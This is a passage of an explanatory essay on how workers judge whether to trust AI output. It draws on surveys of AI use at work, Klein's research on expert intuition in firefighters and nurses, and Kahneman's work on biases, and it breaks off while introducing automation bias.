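# Learning to judge quickly when to trust AI output at work

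## Accepting, checking or rejecting what an AI gives you

People who use AI tools at work decide many times a day whether to use an output as it stands, check it first, or discard it and do the job themselves. Most of these decisions take seconds, and other work is usually waiting.

Suppose an account manager has an hour left in her workday. An AI tool has drafted a one-page summary of a forty-page supplier contract, a spreadsheet formula that totals the quarter's costs by region, and an email telling a client that a delivery will be late. These are ordinary uses of AI. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup that US workers who use AI most often use it for writing, research and problem-solving. The manager can check the email in two minutes because she already knows the facts in it. She can test the formula in perhaps ten minutes by trying it on a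 few rows that she has added up by hand. The summary is harder to check. It reads well, but to find out whether it leaves out a penalty clause, she would have to read the contract, which would take the whole hour.

From here on, a *check* means any step that takes time and tests an output against something other than first impression. Examples include recalculating three rows of a table, opening the contract that the AI summarized, or asking the colleague who negotiated it. Rereading the summary and finding that it still sounds plausible is not a check.

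Researchers distinguish *trust*, an attitude towards a tool, from *reliance*, the behaviour of acting on its output. The two often don't match. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, whatever they think of its quality. The manager may have real doubts about the summary but still send it on because the workday is nearly over.

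*Overreliance* means using an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief in which a language model had produced six citations to cases that did not exist. (Some researchers also use the word for handing a machine a task that people ought to do themselves.) *Underreliance* means discarding or redoing an output that is right. It rarely makes the news because it only wastes time. One common explanation of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. It can't be the only explanation, because a person can check an output carefully and still miss the error.

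### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the worker uses it or does not. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker uses it** | Time saved | Overreliance |
| **Worker does not use it** | Underreliance | Error avoided |

Real outputs don't always divide neatly into right and wrong. A summary can be accurate on nine points and wrong on one, and people may reasonably disagree about whether an email strikes the right tone. Here, an output counts as wrong if using it unchanged would cause a mistake that matters to the job. Checking doesn't need its own cell in the table, because the worker still ends up either using the output or not using it. The table doesn't include the time spent checking.

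An AI tool's *base rate* is how often it is right on a given kind of task. Suppose the manager's tool has a base rate of 90 in 100 on this kind of task. Here is how 100 outputs would turn out for four different people.

| | Right, used | Right, not used | Wrong, used | Wrong, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Redoes everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Redoes 20 picked at random | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
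| Redoes the 20 she doubts most | 76 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The person who uses everything makes the correct choice 90 times in 100, and the person who redoes everything makes it 10 times, but neither distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. The person who picks at random doesn't either, and uses 80 percent of each kind. Only the last person treats the two kinds differently. She uses 84 percent of the right outputs and 40 percent of the wrong ones.

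Researchers increasingly want to measure this difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance as the "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on the difference. The paper adds that someone who follows every suggestion from a highly accurate system may score well but is merely complying. Measuring this ability requires an experimenter who knows the right answers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, but 20 of those tested novices, so some care is needed in applying the results to people at their own jobs.

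The last person in the table makes only 82 correct choices, fewer than the person who uses everything. Whether she is doing better depends on how much harm an error does compared with the time it takes to redo a good output. She could also check her 20 doubtful outputs instead of redoing them. If the check is accurate, she keeps all 90 right outputs and lets only four errors through.

The same numbers illustrate two qualities of judgement that people easily confuse. *Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence in outputs matches how often they are right. The person who picks at random might know the base rate and be 90 percent sure of every output. That is perfect calibration, because 90 in 100 are right, but it doesn't help in deciding which outputs to check. *Sharpness* is how far a person's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the last person is 95 percent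 sure of 80 outputs and 70 percent sure of the other 20. She is perfectly calibrated too, because 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 are right. But her confidence is also sharper, because the 20 outputs she doubts contain six of the ten errors, while a random 20 would contain two on average.

Someone who is sharp but poorly calibrated might sort the outputs into the same two piles but be only 60 percent sure of the good pile and 30 percent sure of the doubtful one. The sorting is as useful as before, but the percentages are far too low, so this person will probably check things that don't need it. The decision to check depends on the *accept threshold*, the probability of being right above which it is better to use an output unchecked than to check it. The well-calibrated manager accepts 80 outputs and checks 20 if her threshold is 90 percent, but at 97 percent she checks everything and her sharpness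 saves her no time.

Quick judgements need valid cues to be accurate. A *valid cue* is a visible feature of a situation that reliably goes with the outcome to be judged. For example, a regional total larger than the company total is a sign of a broken formula. People learn which cues are valid through *feedback*, which here means finding out from a source other than the AI whether an output was right. *Intuition* is a judgement that comes to mind quickly, without conscious reasoning. It includes lucky guesses and prejudices as well as the skilled judgements of someone who has seen many such spreadsheets.

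### How often workers use AI, and how often they say they check it

About half of US employees have to decide at least occasionally whether to accept, check or reject what an AI gives them at work. The best figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on random samples from the company's panel. In August 2026, 16 percent of US employees used AI in their jobs daily, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services and between 8 and 17 percent in other industries.

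A Northeastern University survey from the same summer is consistent with this. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 percent of 20,275 workers used AI for work at least once a month. Gallup's numbers deserve more confidence because the Northeastern respondents came from a non-random online sample, which the researchers reweighted to match the population. Where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer had expected more work from them since the tools arrived, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the time AI saves does not necessarily become time for checking its output.

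Figures on checking are much weaker. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI have used its output at work without evaluating it, and 56 percent have made mistakes in their work because of AI. Euronews (2025) reported the same 56 percent and cited Samantha Gloede, a managing director at the consultancy KPMG, who said that employees feel almost pressured to use the tools for fear of falling behind. The 66 percent includes anyone who has skipped an evaluation even once, so it doesn't show how often employees do so.

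Habitually skipping review seems to be rarer. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 employed US adults, and 35 percent said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026). This survey and the next two come from vendors and were designed at least partly to attract attention. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,037 working US adults commissioned by WalkMe, a software company, in which 90 percent felt confident using AI but only 24.6 percent said it works on the first try. Those answers are compatible, since people may be confident that they can fix a bad first attempt, though WalkMe's chief executive reads them as overconfidence. Connext Global, an outsourcing company, asked 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work what reliable AI looks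 like. Only 17 percent thought AI could run with minimal human involvement, and 70 percent wanted either light review or dedicated oversight, according to HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*.

*The Illusion of Relief* (2026) reports a small academic survey of 44 software practitioners, three quarters of whom use generative AI daily. About 89 percent agreed that humans should remain in control of final decisions, but only 52 percent said that experts individually review the outputs. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the gap between wanting oversight and carrying it out is still large.

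Stated trust is no better a guide to behaviour. Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI. Among executives, 32.8 percent said they trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of non-managerial staff. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, notes that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI advice on consequential decisions.

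All of these are self-reports, which are weak evidence of behaviour. People forget how they handled a routine email, and they differ on what counts as reviewing, which can mean anything from a glance to an hour with the source documents. Nobody can report a mistake they never noticed, so the 56 percent who admit to AI-related mistakes are probably an undercount. The larger problem is that none of these surveys recorded whether the outputs were right, so we can't use them to fill in the four cells. We also can't tell whether workers who skip checks are wrong to do so, because never checking is reasonable if the tool is never wrong.

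### Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself

The most detailed survey of how workers accept, check or reject AI output has the same limits but better questions. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Each described up to three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For every task, the workers rated on a five-point scale their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result. They reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the examples.

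Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Each extra point on the confidence scale roughly halved the odds that a worker reported any, which would reduce an even chance to one in three. Confidence in one's own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30 percent a point, and confidence in evaluating the output raised them by about 36 percent. General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for these task-by-task ratings. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude from this result that whether confidence is protective or risky depends on what the person is confident about.

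Lee and colleagues asked workers about critical thinking in a sense that covers more than checking. Some workers meant the care they put into a prompt, but much of what they described was checking. In the written answers, 114 of the 319 workers said they compared outputs with outside sources, and 23 said they looked up the references the AI had supplied. One nurse, for example, compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines.

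Workers also gave reasons for not thinking critically about AI output. Trust in the tool was a reason for 83 workers, and 55 thought the task was too trivial to bother. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they did not know the subject well enough to tell whether it was right. Lack of time was a reason for 44, including a sales representative with a daily quota who used AI to save time and had little left "to ponder over the result".

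Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation, so it does not show that confidence in AI makes people careless. Workers may be confident in the AI on exactly those tasks where it has served them well, and skip the scrutiny because they don't need it. Distinguishing this from overreliance would require a record of which outputs were wrong. The researchers also noted that some participants confused less effort in general with less critical thinking, and that a person's self-confidence may not match their actual skill. Their participants tended to be young and comfortable with technology.

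### Four answers

There are four views on what the account manager should do at four o'clock. The first is that she should train her intuition until she can spot a bad output the way an experienced professional does, since skilled intuition rests on recognising learned patterns. The second is that she should distrust her quick impressions of AI output, because they can feel just as convincing when they are wrong. The third is that she needs only a simple rule that weighs the effort of checking against the likely harm from an error. The fourth is that her employer or the software should decide in advance which outputs to check, instead of leaving the decision to her.

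These answers rest on different factual beliefs. Training her eye makes sense only if wrong outputs look different from right ones at a glance. If they do, it still matters whether everyday use gives her enough feedback to learn the difference or whether she would need deliberate practice, and how much that practice would help before the effect fades. Judgement that is sound on a quiet morning may also fail when she has an hour left before a deadline. If it does, the case for a fixed rule or for having someone else decide becomes much stronger.

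## The case for training expert intuition

The argument for training the account manager's intuition starts with professionals who make good decisions in seconds. It comes mainly from *naturalistic decision making*, a field that studies how experienced people decide in real settings, often with little time and incomplete information. The psychologist Gary Klein is one of its founders. Its researchers try to find out what experts notice that beginners miss, so that they can teach beginners to notice it.

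### Chess masters and recognition

The field grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. As Larrick and Feiler (2015) explain in *Expertise in Decision Making*, he found that masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less sense of which were promising.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a chessboard and asked them to recall where the pieces stood. Masters did much better than novices if the position came from a real game, but had no advantage if the pieces were placed at random. Masters did better on real positions because they had seen so many games that they took in a familiar group of pieces as a single unit, not simply because they had better memories. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000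 such patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play to build up.

Simon later turned this into a general definition. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. Kahneman and Klein endorse this definition of skilled intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman made his name by studying how intuitive judgements go wrong. They add that a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

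If Simon is right, skilled intuition is a store of patterns that people can acquire. His definition also implies that intuition is limited to the patterns a person has learned.

### How fire commanders decide

Klein is best known for studying fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. The first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's training company, ShadowBox.

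Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents, most of them fires. The officers described each incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then reconstructed the timeline and asked about every point at which the officer could have acted differently. They identified 156 of these decision points, and the officers had dealt with more than three quarters of them in under a minute.

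At 127 of the 156 decision points, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do, without being aware of any alternative. Commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12 percent of cases. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought even that was a radical idea.

Klein and his colleagues built the *recognition-primed decision model* from these interviews. It works like this:

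1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises a familiar type of situation.
2. Recognition brings a typical action to mind, along with expectations about what should happen next.
3. The commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place and looks for problems.
4. If the action seems workable, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander repairs it or drops it and turns to the next most typical action.
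5. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.

Steps 3 and 4 can take almost no time when the match is good. According to Klein's web page on the *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first.

One commander went through four ideas in less than a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a highway sign while two firefighters held on to her. The standard rescue harness straps on from the front, but she was face down. The commander imagined turning her over and rejected the idea when he saw that it would endanger her and the crew. A second type of strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of an adaptation simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily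 from behind.

The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, another crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope. The model explains how people quickly find a workable option, which may not be the best one.

Another case shows the importance of expectations. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together the way they had in his experience.

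These interviews are better evidence of how experts decide than of whether they decide correctly, which Klein and colleagues didn't set out to measure. The officers were also relying on memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old. When officers couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. Klein and colleagues offered the model as a hypothesis that needed further research.

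### How nurses' hunches became a course

Research on nurses comes closer to testing accuracy, because a blood test can later show whether a hunch was right. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter in which nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections even before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

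The researchers used *cognitive task analysis*, structured interviews that take experts through specific incidents instead of asking them for general principles. This produced a list of cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had described. Several of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so experience with adult patients could have misled a nurse. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and created a course for new nurses, which spread widely. Kahneman and Klein don't say how many more infections its graduates caught.

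Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes such interviews in more detail. She studied a related problem, recognizing a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. The early signs of the disease are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. She asked 19 nurses to recall a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, and then cases in which they had suspected it wrongly or missed it. For each case she drew up a timeline and recorded which cues were present each time the nurse's assessment changed.

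Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without distinguishing early signs from late ones. The nurses had a more useful sense of which signs mattered together. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling abdomen, made them watchful. When they saw two or more of these along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor. A late sign, such as a hard abdomen, meant the infant needed immediate attention. Experienced nurses also compared each sign with what was normal for that baby.

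Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to use better strategies than the five less experienced ones, but she found few differences. She suggests that two years of nursing might be enough to learn the strategies. That would encourage anyone hoping to train people quickly, but five nurses are too few to establish it, and an interview may miss differences that would show up at the bedside.

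Researchers still use the method. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), Saravanan, Jones and colleagues used such interviews to write realistic scenarios that teach nursing students to recognise adult sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein spent several years examining their disagreements and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning those cues takes long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

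A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, but public information is unlikely to predict how a stock will do, because the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust an experienced commander's hunch about a building more than a trader's hunch about a stock, however confident the trader feels. The cues don't have to be perfect. Poker players can develop skill even though the best bet sometimes loses. Experts also don't have to be able to name the cues they use, as the nurses showed.

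Kahneman and Klein think that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, unless the feedback is misleading. So the account manager may become good at spotting errors through this kind of practice, even without unusual talent.

The two conditions also help explain why only some professions develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed.

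| Evidence of expertise | Poor performance by experienced people | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

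Shanteau found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, good feedback was available, and the thing they were judging stayed the same. Grain inspectors judge the same kind of thing from year to year, unlike stockbrokers, whose market changes.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear in the last column because they are skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be very good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. The fire study included an extreme example, a blaze at an oil pumping station unlike anything the local fire chiefs had seen. They argued for two days about what to do, and one recalled that "our heads were like stone". They took a week to contain the fire, and succeeded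 largely because they brought in consultants who had dealt with fires of that size.

Fractionated expertise matters a great deal for judging AI output. The account manager might judge AI-written emails well but AI-written summaries poorly. Years of reading supplier contracts will have taught her what contracts contain, but not necessarily what mistakes a language model makes when summarising them. She needs both kinds of knowledge, and she may not notice if she lacks one.

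### A trained eye for AI output

If skilled intuition is a store of patterns, the manager needs a store of the ways in which AI output goes wrong. Each pattern would link something she can see to a likely error and to something she can do about it. Here are some plausible examples:

| What she notices | What may be wrong | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A vague phrase where a contract normally gives a figure | The summary glosses over a clause | Find the clause |
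| No mention of penalties in a summary of a supplier contract | The summary leaves out a clause | Search the contract for "penalty" and "delay" |
| A precise reference that nobody on the team knows | The source doesn't exist | Look it up |
| A total that is far too large for the period | The figures cover the wrong dates | Compare the dates with the request |

A person who knows what ought to be in the summary can notice an omission like the one in the second row, even though it leaves nothing to see, just as the officer in the burning house noticed that it was too quiet. But this only works for things that supplier contracts normally contain. A clause that appears only in this contract could be missing from the summary without surprising anyone.

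Suppose one paragraph of the summary says that the contract runs for two years, that either side can end it with 60 days' notice, and that late deliveries are "subject to the usual remedies". The manager stops at the last phrase. Contracts like this usually state a percentage, and she has seen AI summaries turn vague when the details are in an appendix. She first thinks of searching the contract for "late delivery". When she imagines doing so, she realises that the contract might say "delay", so she decides to search for both and check the appendix on charges. She expects to find a single figure that she can add to the paragraph. If she instead finds three pages of different rates, she discards the paragraph and writes her own.

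This might take five minutes, compared with an hour to read the whole contract. If nothing in the paragraph had stood out, her first idea would have been to use it unchanged. She might then have imagined her director relying on it in a meeting with the supplier, and asked herself what could go wrong.

One reason for the manager to develop intuition, rather than rely on a printed list of warning signs, is that the list may help her at first but get in her way later. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which medical residents diagnosed skin conditions more accurately if they read a list of the visible features before they saw a photograph, probably because the list drew their attention to things they would have overlooked. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph in their usual way.

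The example also shows the weakest point in the case for intuition. If the contract requires 30 days' notice, "60 days" is wrong but looks just as normal as the right answer. The manager could recheck the vague phrase and still send on the wrong number.

### Learning how an AI system fails

To get around this problem, Klein and several colleagues have worked on teaching people, before they see a system's output, where it tends to fail. A manager who knows that her tool often gets notice periods wrong can look them up every time, however convincing the summary is. Her cue to check is the type of task, so the text doesn't have to look suspicious.

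*Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), which Klein co-wrote, reviews ways to explain AI systems without using an algorithm to generate the explanation. One of these is the Cognitive Tutorial, which ShadowBox's *AIQ* (2021) describes as an introduction that gives users a better mental model of the system they use. ShadowBox places it between an instruction manual and a training course. It covers the system's limits, the errors users are likely to meet and the workarounds that experienced users have found. The company gives machine translation as an example, because many people know how to use a translation system but have little idea why it makes mistakes. ShadowBox sells this kind of training, so its description of the benefits isn't independent evidence.

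This approach has some experimental support. In *Explicit Rule Learning*, a dissertation that Mueller supervised, Linja (2023) tested a version of the tutorial built around "rule cards". Each card states a rule about how an AI system behaves, with examples, the conditions that change its output and the probability that it succeeds or fails. Learners work through practice problems and find out immediately whether they were right. Four of the five studies used software that identifies handwritten digits. The fifth used Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, and people who had trained with the rule cards were better at predicting what the car would do.

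That is evidence that people can learn how an AI system tends to behave from a short course with good feedback. It is only indirect evidence about the manager's problem, because a language model can produce any paragraph while a digit classifier has ten possible answers, and because predicting what a system will do is different from judging whether a particular output is right. Starting with explicit rules, as Linja's method does, is consistent with training intuition. Larrick and Feiler say that people generally learn by following conscious instructions first, as learner drivers do, and that the steps become automatic with repetition.

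Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, apply a similar idea to generative AI. They describe "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain who used ChatGPT to build a revenue reporting system in software she had never used before. At first she pasted in its code and nothing worked. She made progress by comparing every result with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounting system, and she learned to catch typical errors, such as figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days. Rousse and Scapini call this practice "calibration", meaning learning to work with the tool rather than matching confidence to accuracy. They recommend practising on low-stakes work and building shared libraries of AI failures, which would let people learn from more errors than they could collect alone.

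Maya is one anonymised case from a consulting project that one of the authors led, so her case shows what is possible, not what is typical. She also had the advantages of fifteen years in restaurant accounting and reliable records to compare the output with. Rousse and Scapini don't think intuition alone is enough. They say that evaluating AI output calls for deliberate judgement because the person evaluating it didn't do the work. They also worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people used to acquire that judgement. In *How to Decide* (2026), an episode of the podcast Bounce! Conversations with Larry Weeks, Klein discussed a similar concern that people who outsource their decisions to AI may lose their expertise.

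### What supporters of intuition have to show

The success of firefighters and nurses doesn't settle the matter for AI output, because both conditions have to hold there too.

The cues that firefighters use come from the physics of fire, so they stay the same from year to year. When water hits the source of a blaze, for example, the smoke turns whitish within about a minute. The cues in AI output depend on how a company built its model, and the company may replace that model next month. Hoefer argues in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* that systems built on language models are harder to form accurate mental models of than traditional software, partly because they are more uncertain and change more. Supporters of training therefore have to show that wrong outputs differ visibly from right ones, or that errors cluster in kinds of task that people can learn to recognise. They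 also have to show that these patterns last long enough to be worth learning.

They also have to show that workers get adequate feedback. The officer in the burning house learned within a minute that he had been right to leave. But if the account manager passes on the wrong notice period, she may not find out until someone tries to end the contract two years later, and by then she may have forgotten that an AI wrote the summary.

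## The case against trusting quick judgement

The fire commanders and nurses in Klein's research acted on hunches that were often right. Other psychologists, in a field called *heuristics and biases*, have studied experienced people whose hunches felt just as convincing but were often wrong. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is the systematic error it can lead to.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who ran the field's first study in 1969, thought that the shortcuts behind quick judgements were quite useful in general but sometimes led to severe errors. A good hunch and a bad one can feel the same, so the account manager can't rely on the feeling to decide which outputs to check.

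### Psychologists against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists predicting things like academic success and violent behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the experts had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglected base rates. For example, a clinician struck by one patient's threatening manner may forget how few patients ever become violent.

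A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, had results more favourable to the experts. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured how much this matters, using data Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the patients' real diagnoses to build these formulas, so each one only imitated a psychologist.

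Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the real diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. Goldberg also built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, and they still beat the psychologists in 72 percent of the comparisons.

The arithmetic shows how an imitation can beat the original. Accuracy here is a correlation, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. Goldberg calculated the accuracy of a formula like this:

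accuracy of the formula = (how well the best possible weighting predicts the diagnosis) × (how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with the best one)

For the typical psychologist, that was 0.46 × 0.68, or 0.31. But the psychologists' actual ratings followed their own weightings imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.77, which lowers 0.31 to about 0.24. They could make up some of the loss by noticing patterns that a weighted sum can't capture, which many clinicians believed were the key to reading this test. This raised the figure only to 0.28, so the psychologists lost more accuracy to boredom, tiredness and distraction than they gained from their subtler insights.

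The difference between 0.31 and 0.28 is small, and neither figure is impressive, but the inconsistency that caused it matters for the account manager. She might send on an AI summary one day but check the same summary on another. A second opinion could help. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, accuracy rose to 0.35. A formula built from the averages did no better, probably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

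### The illusion of validity

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman discovered how little he could rely on his own confidence. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes how he and a colleague assessed candidates for officer training. They watched groups of eight try to cross a six-foot wall using a long log, without touching the wall themselves or letting the log touch the wall or the ground. They noted who took charge and who gave up, and felt they were seeing each man's true nature.

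Every few months the two men learned how their earlier candidates had done at the officer-training school. Their forecasts were only slightly better than blind guesses. Yet when the next group arrived, the men felt as sure of their judgements as ever.

Kahneman named this the *illusion of validity*. He compared it to a visual illusion, which still looks real even when you know it is false. If he is right, warning the manager that her hunches about AI summaries are unreliable may not make her next one feel much less convincing.

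Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested what makes people confident in their predictions. They asked people to predict students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. They explained that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the scores were highly correlated in one pair and unrelated in the other. The unrelated pair allows more accurate predictions, because a second test that usually agrees with the first adds little information. But people were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, because its scores tended to agree.

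Years of experience don't necessarily remove the illusion. Kahneman analysed eight years of results for about 25 wealth advisers at an investment firm, which based their bonuses largely on those results. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to rank near the top each year. But across every pair of years, the average correlation between the advisers' rankings was 0.01. The firm's executives and advisers didn't seem to doubt his findings, but he was quite sure that they carried on as before.

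### The physician who spread typhoid

The wealth advisers could at least have seen from their results that they had no special skill, but feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings where this happens *wicked*. Larrick and Feiler explain that feedback in such a setting may be distorted, ambiguous or delayed, whereas a *kind* setting gives quick, clear feedback.

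Hogarth's best-known example, taken from the writer Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of the patients he picked out did fall ill, but because he was infecting them, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

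Suppose a manager sends round an AI summary that gives the wrong notice period, and a colleague copies it into the team's list of contracts. A month later the manager wonders about the figure, looks at the list and finds that it agrees. She thinks she has checked the summary against another source, but the figure on the list came from the summary she sent.

People may also get feedback on only one of the two choices. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how well the people they hire perform, but not how well the candidates they rejected would have done. Similarly, an account manager who discards an AI draft and writes her own rarely learns whether the draft was right.

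### Why good and bad hunches feel the same

The researcher Shane Frederick has given many students this puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half of the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90 percent at some less selective ones.

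Kahneman and Klein use this puzzle to show that a wrong intuition comes to mind in the same way as a right one. In both cases a single answer appears, and they conclude that "there is no subjective marker" to distinguish an answer based on long practice from one based on a shortcut. People are not good at noticing what their own judgements rest on, even though experts can be very good at noticing that something looks odd in a building or a patient.

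Kahneman argues that confidence depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. People can build a coherent story from very little evidence, and having less evidence may even make it easier, because fewer facts conflict with the story. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by its history instead of by how it feels. This means asking whether the two conditions for skill were met, that is, whether there were valid cues and whether the person had a chance to learn them.

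### Why fluent AI text feels right

This account of confidence suggests that well-written AI text will tend to feel right whether or not it is. A language model can usually produce a summary that is coherent and easy to read. If readers' confidence comes from those qualities, they should be about as confident in a summary with the wrong notice period as in a correct one.

Kahneman also observed that people who face a difficult question often answer an easier one without noticing. The manager's difficult question is whether the summary matches a forty-page contract, and she can't answer it without opening the contract. She can tell at once whether the summary makes sense, and if she mistakes that for an answer to the difficult question, she'll feel that she has evaluated the summary after only reading it.

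The experiment with the aptitude tests suggests another risk. Suppose five paragraphs of the summary all describe the supplier as reliable and the terms as standard. All five come from the same tool, so if it misread the contract at the start, the later paragraphs may repeat the mistake while seeming to confirm it. Agreement among five people who had each read the contract separately would be much better evidence.

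A number from an AI tool may also influence the manager's own estimate, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. People first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 then give much higher estimates than people first asked about $30,000. According to Kahneman and Klein, the two groups' estimates can differ by as much as half the gap between the two figures. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and real estate, and the people affected confidently deny that the anchor influenced them. If the manager reads the AI's estimate of next quarter's costs before making her own, the two may agree partly because she saw the AI's first.

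None of this rules out visible differences between wrong and right AI text. If they exist, a trained reader could learn to look for them instead of relying on a general impression.

### Automation bias

The reasons so far apply to text from any source, but with automated aids people also tend to stop checking for themselves. Kahneman and Klein agree that algorithms need human supervision, but warn that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

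The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this automation bias in aviation, where automated systems monitor the aircraft and alert the crew to problems. It can lead to two kinds of error:

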